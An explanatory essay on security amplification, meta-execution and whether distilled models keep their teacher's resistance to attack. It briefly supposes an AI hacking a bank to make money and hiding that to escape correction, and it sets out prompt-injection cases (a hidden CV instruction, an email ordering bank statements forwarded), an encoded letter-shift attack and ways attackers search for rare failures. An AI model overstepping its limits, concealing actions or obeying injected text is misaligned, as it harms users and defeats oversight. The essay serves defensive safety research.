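# Security amplification and whether distillation brings back adversarial vulnerabilities

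## Amplification, distillation and adversarial inputs

Security amplification is the problem of using an AI system that an attacker can fool to build a larger system that is much harder to fool. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano posed it in 2016 as part of a plan for training AI systems, now called iterated amplification. He proposed splitting a task into many small steps and letting each step read only a little of the input, since a short fragment leaves an attacker less room than a whole document does. Such a system is slow and expensive to run, so the plan also calls for distillation, which means training one fast model (the student) to reproduce what the slow system (the teacher) does. The student reads the whole input at once, and it is an open question whether it is still hard to fool.

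### The loop

Suppose the starting agent, A, is a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot. Amplify(A) is a bigger system in which a coordinator, at first a human, works on a harder question by calling A many times. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes one version. The coordinator reads the question and passes A a subquestion that would help answer it. A answers, the coordinator asks another, and after a fixed number of subquestions the coordinator writes the final answer. OpenAI's summary of the same work, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), gives the example of defending a computer network. A person who could not do the whole job could still split it into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. These parts can be split again, down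 to questions as small as whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

Each run of Amplify(A) yields a question-answer pair. Distill(Amplify(A)) is a model trained on many of these pairs to answer a question in a single call. It replaces A, the coordinator builds a new amplified system out of calls to it, and the loop repeats. In the 2018 version, A begins by answering at random, so the coordinator has to work without its help, and the model learns to copy the easy answers that a person can give unaided. The coordinator can then use the model to help with slightly harder questions, and gradually progress to harder ones. A second model learns to imitate the coordinator's decisions, so a person doesn't have to work through every question.

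Distillation keeps the number of calls per question from growing exponentially with the number of rounds. Suppose that Amplify(A) makes ten calls to A. Without distillation, the next round would use ten copies of Amplify(A), each making ten calls, and after n rounds a single question would require 10ⁿ calls, or a million by the sixth round. With distillation, every round starts from a model that answers in one call, so a question takes ten calls during training, however many rounds came before, and one call after training.

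Christiano and colleagues tested the amplification and distillation loop on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, using a hand-written algorithm in place of the human. The student learned almost as fast as a model trained directly on correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of example decompositions, while direct training needed tens of millions of examples. The experiments measured learning and did not include an attacker.

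Two features of that work still matter for security. First, the student does not have to copy the teacher's method. Christiano and colleagues write that the decomposition is "discarded as an artifact of training", and that the student may learn to treat the problem as a whole. They consider this an advantage because solving a problem in separate pieces can be much less efficient. Second, only the coordinator had a restricted view in their implementation. It saw questions and answers but never the full material, while A took in all of the material every time. Meta-execution, Christiano's scheme for security, goes further by never giving any single step the whole input.

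### Attacks, and how researchers count them

An adversarial input is an input chosen to make a system misbehave. It may be a photograph with a few altered pixels, a position on a Go board or a paragraph in an email. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines "adversarial example" more narrowly, as a "modified testing sample that induces misclassification or misbehavior" in a deployed model.

The two best-known kinds of adversarial input to language models are prompt injection and the jailbreak. Prompt injection exploits the practice of combining a developer's instructions and untrusted text in a single prompt. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025) describes a recruiter's tool that uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides an instruction in the CV to approve it, and the model does. A jailbreak is a prompt that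 gets a model to comply with a request its makers trained it to refuse. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak, whereas in the CV example the user is the victim and the attacker never uses the tool.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal, so it depends on how researchers define an attempt and the goal. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that arranges meetings by email. They simulated 100 pairs of people, planted a marker word in the private calendar entries, had the other party send a malicious email, and counted a success whenever the marker appeared in something the agent sent. For a shopping agent, they looked only at products that the agent picked in at least three of five trials without an attack, and counted a success when an attack steered it away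 from the product in three of five trials. Both definitions are sensible, but the resulting success rates are not directly comparable.

The value of a test also depends on whether its attacks are static or adaptive. Static attacks are fixed in advance, without regard to the defence. Adaptive attacks are designed against the particular defence under test, usually over many tries. Jacob and colleagues note that detectors and specially trained models often do well against static collections of attacks and then fail against adaptive ones. A high success rate for static attacks is therefore good evidence that a system is insecure, but a low rate shows little, because security depends on how the system handles the worst input that exists and a static test covers only a sample of inputs.

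### Random failure is a different problem

Language models also go wrong without anyone's help. Their output involves chance, and on some question a model may fail one time in a hundred. Repetition takes care of that. Ask three copies and go with the majority: if each fails independently with probability ε, the group fails with probability

3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³,

which for ε = 0.01 is about 0.0003, or three in ten thousand. Christiano's name for lowering the rate of random failures by combining agents is reliability amplification. The mathematics behind the vote is old. The classical jury theorem, which *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (2026) extends to AI agents, holds that a majority vote gets ever closer to certainty as the number of voters grows, provided that they err independently and each is right more often than not.

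Suppose an attacker has found an argument that persuades A to give away a password 95 times in 100. If ten copies of A see the argument, nearly all of them will give the password away. With ε = 0.95, the formula for a vote among three copies gives a failure rate of more than 99%, slightly worse than for a single copy. Voting helps only when each voter is right more often than not. That condition can hold on average over the questions people normally ask and still be false for the one question the attacker picked.

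A team of different agents may do better than a team of copies. *Diverse Randomized Agents Vote to Win*, a study of voting motivated by computer Go, shows in a theoretical model that copies of a single agent must make a significant number of mistakes, while a diverse team approaches perfection as it grows. Diversity helps against an attacker only to the extent that the agents have different weaknesses, and the attacker can search for an input that fools most of them. Security amplification is a different approach, in which most of the copies never read the attack.

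### An email assistant

Suppose that a user asks an assistant to find Dana's email about lunch and add the lunch to the calendar. A planning model reads only this request and produces an instruction, in a fixed form, to fetch Dana's latest email, get the date, and create an entry called "Lunch with Dana". A reading model receives the email and a fixed question, "Which date does the sender propose?", and may return only a date or the word "none". Ordinary code fetches the email, checks that the reading model has returned a real date, discards anything else, and writes the entry.

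The meeting agent of Jacob and colleagues is close to this. Its email-reading model can return only time slots from a preset list, and any description of the meeting is passed in a variable that the model with calendar access never reads.

Next, suppose Dana's email contains a hidden passage telling the assistant to drop its task, search for the user's bank statements and forward them to a stranger. Even if the passage takes over the reading model completely, that model still cannot search or send anything. It can only return a date or "none", and the attacker can choose which. If the code accepts any of the next 365 days, there are 366 possible outputs, so the attacker controls about 8.5 bits of information. The worst result is that the user goes to lunch on the wrong day or misses it. If Dana herself is the attacker, she gains nothing, because she could have proposed a wrong date in plain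 words. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) makes the same observation about an agent that searches for invoices, where a malicious file can at most be counted as an invoice, as a real invoice would be anyway.

This protection depends on tightly limiting what the reading model may return. A list of a hundred dates could carry 850 bits, enough for about a hundred letters of text, which is why Jacob and colleagues cap the length of lists. If the model may draft a reply to Dana, the protection is mostly lost. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an assistant whose sequence of actions is fixed before it reads any email, and find that a hidden passage could still make it look up sensitive information and hide it in the outgoing reply as invisible characters. The narrow version is safer but less useful, because it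 cannot handle an email that proposes "the Thursday after the conference, unless Priya objects".

To distil the assistant, the company runs it for a few months and stores the request, the email and the resulting calendar command for every job. It then trains one model to read the request and the email together and produce the command in a single call. On ordinary mail, the student does what the assistant did, but faster and more cheaply.

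Dana's hostile email arrives again, but this time its hidden passage sits in the same prompt as the user's request. David C writes that a language model has no separate categories for data and instructions, and that "there is only ever 'next token'", where a token is a word or a piece of one. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) concludes that all the text in an agent's prompt can influence what the model does, since every input token can contribute to the output. Forwarding the bank statements was impossible in the old assistant, but in the student it is at best unlikely, and how unlikely depends on the training.

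The harm the email can do also depends on the software around the student. If the company leaves its old code in place, the student can only create a dated calendar entry, and the bank statements are still safe. The email can now affect the entry's title, which used to depend on the request alone, but that is a nuisance. If the company gives the student a full set of tools because it wants one model for all the assistant's jobs, the student can forward the statements. David C advises relying mainly on safeguards outside the language model. Teacher and student should therefore be compared with the same safeguards around them. Otherwise the comparison measures the loss of a filter and shows little about distillation.

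The student could be as hard to hijack as its teacher if it learned exactly the rule that holds in the stored records, where the only part of an email that affects the outcome is the date it proposes. But other rules fit the same records. If the emails only ever asked for lunch, "do what the email asks" fits too. Adding hostile emails to the records, each paired with the teacher's harmless response, would help rule that out, at least for attacks that resemble the ones in the records.

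### Three questions

The first question is whether the decomposed system is more secure than the model inside it, because otherwise the student has no security gain to keep or lose. The email assistant's design nearly guarantees a gain, but this is an easy case because the task needs only a single date from the email. Many tasks need far more information from the text they work on. Researchers can test for a gain by attacking A and Amplify(A) with equal effort and comparing which fails sooner.

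The next question is whether the student, Distill(Amplify(A)), is as secure as its teacher, Amplify(A). It might match the teacher, fall back to the level of A, or end up somewhere in between.

Training might also add weaknesses that neither A nor Amplify(A) had. Suppose one supplier's emails all carry the same footer and never propose a date. A student could learn from the records to answer "none" whenever an email contains that footer, and anyone could then keep lunches off the calendar by pasting the footer into an email. The teacher's answers don't depend on the footer, so this flaw would come from the training alone, and attacks developed against the teacher would not reveal it.

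A single experiment could address all three questions by running adaptive attacks on A, on a secured Amplify(A) and on the student trained from it, but nobody appears to have published one. The existing evidence comes from separate studies of agent systems with separate parts, image classifiers, Go programs and distilled language models.

Small differences in the answers would matter a good deal, because the student becomes the A of the next round and the effects compound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that amplification makes attacks ten times harder to find and distillation then makes them twice as easy to find. Each round makes attacks five times harder to find, and six rounds make them more than 15,000 times harder. If distillation instead makes attacks ten times easier to find, there is no gain after six rounds.

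## The argument that small steps make a system harder to attack

Christiano's 2016 proposal starts from the observation that human judgement fails on some inputs because of trickery, threats or a bug in the screen that displays the question. A model that learns to imitate a person will fail on many of the same inputs. Christiano hoped that alternating security amplification with distillation would remove these inherited weaknesses a few at a time. He treated weaknesses that come from training as a separate problem.

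He measures security by how hard it is to find an input on which the system behaves badly, failing to do even roughly what people want. The share of bad inputs is a poorer measure, because a system that fails on one input in a trillion is still insecure if an attacker can find that input in an afternoon. If finding a bad input takes an exponential amount of work, nobody will come across one in practice.

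If the starting agent, A, answers in a second, the amplified system may take a day, but each round of amplification should multiply the attacker's work. If finding an attack on A takes 100 hours, ten rounds of doubling raise that to about 100,000 hours, while ten rounds that each add 100 hours raise it to only 1,100. Difficulty isn't a single number, since it depends on what the attacker knows and can do, and Christiano asks only that it grow in some reasonable sense.

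Amplification probably can't fix an agent that often fails on random inputs, so A has to be fairly secure at the start. Christiano thinks people are secure enough. The method also has to work on undiscovered vulnerabilities, because the attacker may be cleverer than the people who build the defence.

### How meta-execution reads a message

In meta-execution, copies of A exchange messages. A message is a short text that may contain pointers to other messages or to agents, and a copy can pass a pointer on without opening it. A long email becomes a tree of small messages. The root might be "the email with sender [1] and body [2]", and opening [2] might show "the text with first paragraph [3] and remaining paragraphs [4]".

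The process starts with a question such as "what should an agent in state [red] do after receiving input [blue]?" The copy of A that handles it sees only that sentence. It may open a pointer, start a new agent, send an agent a message and read the reply, or finish by replying to whoever asked. Suppose the question is which day Dana's email proposes for lunch. One copy asks another whether the text at pointer [3] mentions a day. The second copy passes the sentences of that text to other copies, and further down the chain a copy opens a pointer, sees the word "Friday" and reports it.

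Messages and agents never change, so asking an agent a question produces a new agent that remembers the exchange. A copy that reads something harmful can therefore affect the rest only through the messages it sends. Each copy also has a budget of operations. The first might get a billion, opening a pointer or sending a message uses one, and a copy that asks for help has to hand over part of what it has left. At the end, ordinary code turns the answer into text through very small yes-or-no questions, such as whether the first character's numerical code is even, and it can repeat a question if it gets any other reply.

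What a copy sees depends partly on the attacker's input and partly on how other copies have processed it. Those other copies try not to produce any message that a copy of A would mishandle, and Christiano hopes that overcoming their efforts will take the attacker extra work. Copies that read the input directly don't have this protection, but they see only small pieces of it.

### The magic phrase

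Christiano's simplest example is an agent that fails whenever it reads the words "not playing solitaire". To make the case harder, he supposes that even thinking of the phrase makes it fail. Showing the agent one letter at a time would then not protect it, because it might guess the ending after reading "not playing so".

Suppose the input is "Dana is not playing solitaire". Meta-execution would handle it roughly as follows.

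1. A copy of A receives the message "the string with list of characters [x]" and leaves [x] closed.
2. Copies that look at a few characters each find where the words begin and end, and the message becomes "the sentence with list of words [x]". Behind each word stands a copy of A that has read that word alone and can answer questions about it.
3. Other copies question these word-readers, work out the grammar, and build the message "the assertion that [x] satisfies property [y]". Opening [y] shows "does not satisfy the property [z]", opening [z] shows "is currently performing action [w]", and so on down to single words.

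The system now has the meaning of the sentence, although no copy has seen the three words together.

The danger returns when the system uses that meaning, because a copy that has to tell another copy what Dana is doing may happen to choose exactly those words. Christiano proposes that the copies vary their wording at random. The attacker then has to create a situation in which the copies are likely to produce the phrase themselves, which should be much harder than typing it into an email. This works only for rare phrases. If A failed on "one more", the copies could not avoid the phrase however careful they were, and Christiano would say that A was never secure enough to begin with.

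The randomness helps less the more often the idea comes up. Suppose, for illustration, that the copies have 64 equally likely ways to express the idea, that only one of these makes a copy fail, and that one failing copy is enough to ruin a run. If the idea comes up once, the system fails one time in 64, and a majority vote among three independent runs lowers that to less than one in a thousand. If the attacker can get the system to restate the idea 100 times, 79% of runs will fail, and voting no longer helps. Christiano concedes that a longer computation gives the harmful wording more chances to appear. He would leave the remaining risk to reliability amplification, as long as that risk is small.

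Christiano would spread the work of parsing a thousand-word message over several rounds of amplification, because parsing it one word at a time seems to require far too much computation. The system would split the message into sentences and pass each one to an agent that an earlier round has already taught to handle sentences safely.

### Compelling arguments and broken intuitions

Splitting a text into words doesn't protect against a bad argument, because the system still has to evaluate the argument at some point. Christiano expects arguments from other people to make A's beliefs more accurate on the whole, but he worries that something much more intelligent than a person might convince A of almost anything.

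Under meta-execution, the copies would have to judge such an argument without reading it whole. They would ask "does conclusion [x] follow from premises [a] and [b]?" and decide in the abstract how to answer. Christiano thinks whether they could do this is largely an empirical question. If they can, the system has a record of its own reasoning that other copies can check. He calls an evaluation incorrect if someone who fully understood how it went would not think they should have been persuaded. A bad argument that succeeds must therefore exploit a weakness inside one of the steps or mislead the system about whether the steps together justify the conclusion. More splitting may repair a bad step, just as splitting a sentence into words made it safer.

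Misjudging the steps as a whole could be much harder to fix. An attacker might find an argument that convinces the system and leaves a record of the evaluation that also looks convincing when the system checks it, as does the record of that check, and so on at every level. Christiano calls this a fixed point. It would limit security, because no number of rounds could make the system harder to attack than this argument is to find. Suppose an ordinary attack takes 1,000 hours to find, the fixed point takes a million, and each round makes ordinary attacks ten times harder to find. After three rounds, ordinary attacks also take a million hours, and further rounds don't make the system any harder to attack.

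Christiano isn't sure that a fixed point would be a flaw. He finds it hard to construct a plausible example, and he suggests that an argument that survives every level of scrutiny is probably convincing for reasons we would endorse. That reply is hard to reconcile with his own definition of security, which depends on whether the system does roughly what people want, because a false conclusion that passes every check can still lead the system to do something terrible. He allows that a plainly wrong argument of this kind is conceivable, but he thinks it much more likely that the copies won't manage to evaluate arguments abstractly, in which case somebody has to read them whole.

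Christiano's last example is a broken intuition. Some questions may take only twenty seconds to ask, and a person may answer them by intuition without being able to give reasons. Most of these reactions may be sound while a few are wildly unreliable. Christiano imagines a thought experiment about simulations and torture that makes a person panic and answer irrationally, and an attacker could make the whole decision depend on that answer. The system can't break such a reaction into smaller steps, but it can ask the question in many random variants, look for signs that this sort of question tends to mislead, compare the answers to similar questions, and treat a reaction of "this is extraordinarily important" as one piece of evidence among others. These measures help when the error comes from how the question is phrased, but they help less when people get the underlying matter wrong under any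 phrasing. Christiano again doubts that "vulnerability" is the right word for that second case.

Researchers can test these ideas without any AI by having people play every copy. Christiano proposed choosing a simple idea and seeing whether people could make decisions in small steps without ever encountering that idea, even when an opponent picks the inputs. He spent part of a summer experimenting with meta-execution and became more optimistic, but he reported only impressions, not measurements. He also warned that even if meta-execution works, its effect on security will probably be hard to determine.

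### Measuring how simple a question is

Christiano later made a more general argument, in which an attack is a sequence of messages that makes an agent stop cooperating with the person it is talking to. He calls an agent corrigible if it cooperates, meaning that it is honest, volunteers useful information and follows instructions.

The argument assumes that every question has a complexity. The simplest attack on an individual agent has complexity k_A. The foundational queries, which are too simple to break down further, are at level k_0. A group can split any question above k_0 into simpler ones. If k_0 is below k_A, the foundational queries are all safe, and the group gains some security over its members. For example, if k_A is 30, an individual might fall for a question of complexity 31, but the group splits it into questions of complexity at most 29, none of which can be an attack. The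 simplest attack on the group must therefore be more complex than 31. A group made of such groups will be even harder to attack, and Christiano hopes that after enough rounds no feasible attack remains.

This requires a definition of complexity under which the pieces really are simpler than the whole. Christiano imagines that someone asks him to make up a question at random, by any method that isn't actively malicious. Some of the time he might type random characters, or ask about an event in his own life. Half of the time he invents one question, imagines working on it, and picks a subquestion that comes up along the way. Let µ(Q) be the probability that he ends up with question Q. Its complexity is then

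k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

Complexity is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A question he would produce once in 1,024 attempts has a complexity of 10 bits, and each additional bit halves the probability.

A subquestion Q′ is simpler than its parent Q if Christiano is more likely to produce it. He could reach Q′ through any of the questions Q₁, Q₂, … that give rise to it. If each of them has N subquestions, then

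µ(Q′) ≥ (µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …) / 2N,

where the 2 is there because he uses this method half of the time, and the N because he picks one subquestion out of N. Q′ is therefore simpler than Q provided that Q accounts for less than 1/(2N) of the total in the brackets. In other words, someone who sees only the subquestion must have little chance of guessing where it came from. For N = 16 the limit is 1/32, so each subquestion has to discard about 5 bits of information about its parent.

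Christiano's example is the subquestion "when did [a] happen?", which might come from "was [a] a cause of the Great Depression?" or "was [a] a consequence of the Spanish flu?" If 100 equally likely questions could lead to it, it discards 6.6 bits. The first 5 bits only break even, so it is at least 1.6 bits simpler than its parent. If only ten questions could lead to it, the formula doesn't guarantee any reduction, although the subquestion might still be simple for other reasons. Subquestions need to be generic, because one that carries the names and circumstances of the original case hardly reduces the complexity and may pass an attack on intact.

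Christiano proposes to check by brute force that the simple questions are safe. A person who writes a question every 30 seconds for 40 hours a week produces about 200,000 in a year, and ten people produce two million. He guesses that people who try to write attacks will find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would, so the ten people's work for a year is equivalent to testing between 20 million and two billion random questions. He therefore considers it easy to test whether 100 million (10⁸) random questions contain an attack, and he would feel fairly safe relying on a set of that size. He would feel unsafe with 10³⁰ and doesn't know at what size between the two attacks would start to appear. No team could test 10³⁰ questions, since that would take 5 × 10²⁰ years even at two billion a year.

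Random sampling can miss attacks even at the smaller size. If an attack has a probability of one in 100 million, 100 million random draws will miss it 37% of the time. With 500 million draws, the chance of missing it falls below 1%.

The definition is the weaker part of the argument. Christiano writes that there is "no way that this is the right definition" and expects that someone will find a better one. He suspects that a proof would need a way of splitting questions that links any small set of them to many questions outside it. Complexity also differs from the difficulty of an attack, which is what he set out to measure in 2016. µ describes how often a well-meaning person would hit on a question by chance, but an attacker doesn't search that way. A string of gibberish may be extremely improbable under µ, and so very complex, yet a program might find it in an hour. An increase in the complexity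 of the simplest attack therefore does not show that attackers will need longer to find one.

### An overseer who sees ten words

William Saunders, an AI safety researcher, converted Christiano's two set sizes into familiar kinds of input to show what they mean for the overseer, the person in the middle of the system. A high-bandwidth overseer has between 15 minutes and a day for each task and may read as much of the input as time allows. A low-bandwidth overseer may read only messages from a limited set, small enough for others to check for attacks, and must pass everything else on unread.

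| Kind of input | 10⁸ possible messages | 10³⁰ possible messages |
|---|---|---|
| Greyscale image with 16 shades | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |
| Ordinary English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Any words from a list of 10,000 | 2 words | 7 words |
| Any lowercase letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |

Messages can be longer if they are in ordinary English rather than arbitrary words, because most strings of words never occur in ordinary English. Even so, the set that Christiano considers safe limits the overseer to about one short sentence.

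Saunders also points out that such an overseer could be a lookup table. Because the set of messages is finite, someone could record the person's response to each one and then use the table instead. Ten people writing one entry every 30 seconds would take 50 years to fill a table of 10⁸ entries, which is long but conceivable. Anyone who doubts that a huge number of table lookups could accomplish a task should also doubt that a low-bandwidth overseer could. Saunders concludes that people would first have to work out explicitly how to reason in small steps, and that the AI would learn from that work rather than really learning to reason from humans.

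Iterated amplification seems more plausible with a high-bandwidth overseer, who can apply common sense to a whole problem, and researchers could build some version of it today. But if an attack compromises one copy of that overseer, that copy can pass the attack on to others, and the risk grows with the number of copies. Saunders warns against assuming that one system has the advantages of both high-bandwidth and low-bandwidth oversight. The familiar picture of sensible people dividing up a job describes the high-bandwidth version, but Christiano's security argument depends on the low-bandwidth one.

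### Knowledge that splitting destroys

In a note he later added to his 2016 proposal, Christiano wrote that he still thought the basic approach plausible, but that it was now clear that "meta-execution on its own can't work". The note gives no reason. His plan also drew serious criticism, some of it in response to prizes he offered. He paid $5,000 to the computer scientist Wei Dai, $3,000 to Eric Langlois and $2,000 to Saunders.

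Wei Dai's example is translation. Someone who translates well from French has absorbed many patterns from sentences they have read. They can't list these patterns and can only use them by reading a sentence and letting a translation come to mind. If no copy of the translator may read a whole sentence, that knowledge becomes unusable and the translations get worse. After enough rounds of splitting, the system may have no knowledge of French and only be able to recommend a dictionary.

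Christiano accepts this but proposes to keep splitting tasks. The result is what he calls an impoverished overseer, who can answer only the billion most common queries. He considers the loss acceptable if many copies of this overseer can still learn to make good use of outside sources, including human translators. But a translator who reads the whole French text can also be fooled by what it says. Christiano says the system would have to weigh the benefit of each source against the risk, and he claims only to have separated that problem from the problem of training the agent.

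Some tasks that seem to need a view of the whole can still be done when split into small steps. Christiano describes a game in which two debaters argue before a judge about what a picture shows. One says it's a cat because it has pointy ears, then that two lines meeting at an angle of 60 degrees separate the left ear from the background, and so on, until they disagree about a single pixel, which the judge may look at. After three rounds, he thought the honest debater could win quite easily, and he took this as strong evidence that an amplified system could classify images by running the same chain of claims upwards from the pixels. Three informal rounds are weak evidence for that, and the process takes vastly more steps than glancing at the picture.

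The plan therefore depends on whether enough copies of an impoverished overseer can still reason about anything, a property called universality. Christiano's later *Towards formalizing universality* requires a universal question-answering system to be better informed than any particular computation simpler than itself. He writes there that the alignment of iterated amplification largely depends on whether an idealised tree of people, each able to consult others like themselves, has this property. He thinks that if amplification works, it is about equally likely to rely on a small core of reasoning that people understand explicitly or on a messy core that the system picks up from humans.

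Wei Dai then applied the translation example to cooperation itself. A helpful person has to guess what a request means, form a picture of the requester, and balance the requester's wishes against their interests. Much of this skill is as hard to put into words as a translator's. An overseer who sees only fragments will tend to read requests too literally without noticing. Learning these skills from outside humans doesn't solve the problem either, because large chunks of material might corrupt those humans and small chunks would lose the information the system needs. Wei Dai concluded that he saw no safe way for the system to learn corrigibility.

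In the discussion that followed, he imagined asking an AI to make money, and the AI hacking into a bank because it doesn't know that the user would object. Christiano counts that as a failure of competence, and expects a reasonably capable agent to avoid it. The AI would be incorrigible only if it hid the hacking to escape correction. The distinction is defensible, but it limits what the complexity argument can show. An attacker who exploits the system's poor understanding to make it hack a bank has still succeeded by the 2016 standard, which requires a system to do roughly what people want.

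Wei Dai also argued that iterated amplification can't be both safe and as capable as other AI, because safety requires splitting tasks finely and matching other AI requires not doing so. Christiano answered that he is trying to match particular training methods, such as reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), rather than every way of making an AI more capable. He thinks copying human expertise raises problems that may have no clean solution. This considerably limits what the method promises for an email assistant, since most of its job is reading people's prose.

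### Harmless steps that add up to harm

A group can behave badly even when all its members behave well. In Christiano's example, one copy asks "What does the user want?" and gets a description of the user's values. It then asks "What behaviour is best according to those values?" Each question seems innocent, but together they commit the group to pursuing its own estimate of the user's values. If that estimate is wrong, a user who tries to correct the group becomes an obstacle to what it is pursuing. Christiano would instead ask, "Given my best guess about the user's values, what should I do?", because a sensible answer may be to check with the user. The people who act as overseers therefore need more than good intentions; they need to know which ways of splitting a problem are dangerous, which Christiano regards as an unsolved theoretical question.

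He also worries about ideas or habits that spread from copy to copy simply because they are good at spreading, and that might come to pursue goals of their own. He thinks applying security and reliability amplification to whole groups would probably deal with this, but he finds the matter confusing and says the tools for analysing it don't exist yet.

Langlois showed how an attacker might exploit the gap between the individual copies and the group. He argued that meta-execution is Turing-complete, meaning it can carry out any computation a computer can, given enough time and memory. One pointer can hold the contents of the memory and another can mark the computation's current position. An input might then contain a program that the copies would run without any of them seeing anything suspicious.

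Suppose an attacker emails a list of letters and explains that moving each one three places forward in the alphabet reveals the expected reply. A copy of A gets the question "Which letter comes three places after C?" and correctly answers F. Other copies supply the remaining letters, and together the letters spell an order to forward the user's bank statements. Every copy has answered honestly and correctly, but the attacker has chosen the group's output. A budget does little to prevent this, because a program this small needs only a few hundred steps.

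The framework's ability to run any program doesn't mean that a particular agent will run whatever it finds in an email. Careful copies could refuse to follow procedures that come from outside. Langlois doubts that a system could do that and still be useful for general questions. His doubt is reasonable, since a system that works out the rent due under a contract has to follow the contract's formula. Ordinary software also often turns out to be able to run arbitrary programs, a property called accidental Turing-completeness. *Surprisingly Turing-Complete* argues that this property will almost inevitably appear in any reasonably complex system unless someone actively prevents it. Langlois's own comparison is to return-oriented programming, in which an attacker who has diverted a program's flow strings together fragments of its existing code to make it do something new.

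Saunders added that narrow views may make this kind of attack harder to catch. A person who reads the whole email will probably wonder why the sender wrote the reply in code, but a copy that receives a question about the letter C has no reason to. Splitting the input may therefore make each copy harder to corrupt but the whole system easier to misuse. The copies could search the email for hidden instructions, as Christiano suggests for broken intuitions, but that search would also consist of small steps with narrow views.

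The objection proves less than it may seem to. In *Our misuse of "Turing completeness" and "weird machine" is harmful and confusing* (2018), the security researcher Thomas Dullien complains that his field treats Turing-completeness as a sign of weakness. Programs that draw fonts on a screen are Turing-complete, and a machine with a single suitable instruction can be too. He argues that security depends on which states an attacker can bring the system into. Dana's email may set off any computation inside the calendar assistant's reading model, but the surrounding code will still accept only a date or "none". A meta-execution system that writes free-form answers has no such limit, so an attacker who can make its copies run a program can make it give any answer.

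## What the theory says about the distillation step

Amplification and distillation are meant to remove only the weaknesses that a student inherits from people. In his 2016 proposal, Christiano names two other sources of weakness: the learning process, which can introduce vulnerabilities, and possible limits on the model's ability to represent or learn secure behavior.

The email assistant could have all three problems. If the people who supplied its first examples trusted any message that claimed to come from a bank's fraud department, the model learned to trust such messages too. Splitting the task helps with this inherited weakness because the copies that decide what to do no longer read the message. It doesn't help when a student learns from the supplier's footer to answer "none", since that flaw comes from training. It also doesn't help if the student is too small. The teacher can make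 thousands of calls on a long and confusing email, while the student gets one. If no model of the student's size gives a safe answer to every email, more data won't fix that.

Christiano's argument that simple questions are safer than complex ones applies only to the teacher, so a student distilled from a perfectly secure teacher could still be easy to attack.

### What the training examples leave out

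The assistant's security comes from its structure, which a short equation can describe. Let r be the user's request, e the email, h the reading model, and g the rest of the system, which works only from the request and the reading model's answer. The teacher's output is

T(r, e) = g(r, h(e)).

This holds whatever the email says and whatever the reading model has learned, so the email can affect the output only by changing which of the 366 possible answers h returns.

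The student is a single function S(r, e), and training adjusts it until it matches T on the stored records. Nothing in a record shows that the email could have influenced only the date. A company might have a million records, but there are about 10¹⁴³ possible emails of 100 characters, even counting only lowercase letters and spaces. Many functions fit those records, and how the student treats all other emails depends on which of these functions training produces.

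Developers can put some of the structure back into the data. Whenever the reading model returns the same date for two emails, the teacher must also give the same command for both. They can swap one email for the other, check whether the student's output changes, and train the student on every case where it does, but this only covers the pairs they try.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) notes that a model trained to imitate an amplified human reaches its target only in the limit of perfect prediction over all possible inputs. That limit requires infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. Christiano similarly told Wei Dai that he doesn't expect any model to learn to approximate another well on every input. His plan therefore needs something besides imitation to keep the distilled model safe on inputs outside its training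 examples.

### One harmful input in a million

Suppose that a student departs harmfully from its teacher on one input in a million. The company runs 100,000 random tests, and the student passes all of them with probability

(1 − 10⁻⁶)^100,000 ≈ e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.90.

An attacker who then tries ten million inputs can expect ten hits, and their chance of finding none is e^(−10), or about one in 22,000.

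The calculation assumes that the company and the attacker draw inputs independently from the same source, that the student doesn't change in the meantime, and that the company recognises every harmful departure it sees. It also assumes that the attacker can make ten million attempts and see the results. Limiting how often each customer may use the student makes this harder, but the limit is useless against someone who has a copy of the model.

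More testing is of limited help. About three million tests without a failure would give the company 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million. But to hold the attacker's chance of success over ten million attempts to 1%, the rate must be about one in a billion. Showing that with the same confidence takes three billion tests without a failure, or 300 for every attempt the attacker can make.

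Real attackers also don't search at random. Suppose the student fails only when 20 yes-or-no features of an email, such as whether it opens with a greeting, match one particular combination. A random email matches all 20 about once in a million times (2²⁰ is 1,048,576). But if the attacker can see the probability the student gives to the harmful command, and each correct feature raises it a little, the attacker can change one feature at a time, keep the changes that help, and succeed in at most 21 attempts. Real models rarely give such consistent feedback, but any hint of progress shortens the search. An attacker may also write emails unlike any the company normally receives, and a failure rate measured on normal mail doesn't cover those.

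Whether one failure in a million matters depends on what a failure can do. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, distinguish low-stakes settings, where no single action is catastrophic and good average performance is enough, from high-stakes settings, where the worst case matters. A student that can forward bank statements is in a high-stakes setting, unlike one that can only book lunches. In the AXRP podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler credits Christiano with this way of dividing up the alignment problem. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) criticises the common assumption that systems will naturally become robust as they become more capable, and raises the possibility that worst-case performance will keep lagging behind.

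### Using the teacher to test the student

Christiano hoped to close the gaps by making the amplified system search for the student's bad inputs. He wanted every agent in the loop to satisfy two guarantees. Under the performance guarantee, the agent does well on average over the tasks it faces. Under the control guarantee, it never works against the people overseeing it, whatever the input. The argument that both guarantees survive each round is an induction:

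1. Assume that A has both guarantees, and that Amplify(A) therefore has them too.
2. Train a student to do what Amplify(A) does. Training improves average performance, so the student acquires the performance guarantee fairly directly.
3. Give Amplify(A) another task, which is to find an input on which the student behaves malignly.
4. Retrain the student on whatever turns up, and repeat until nothing does.
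5. Conclude that the student also has the control guarantee, and use it as the next A.

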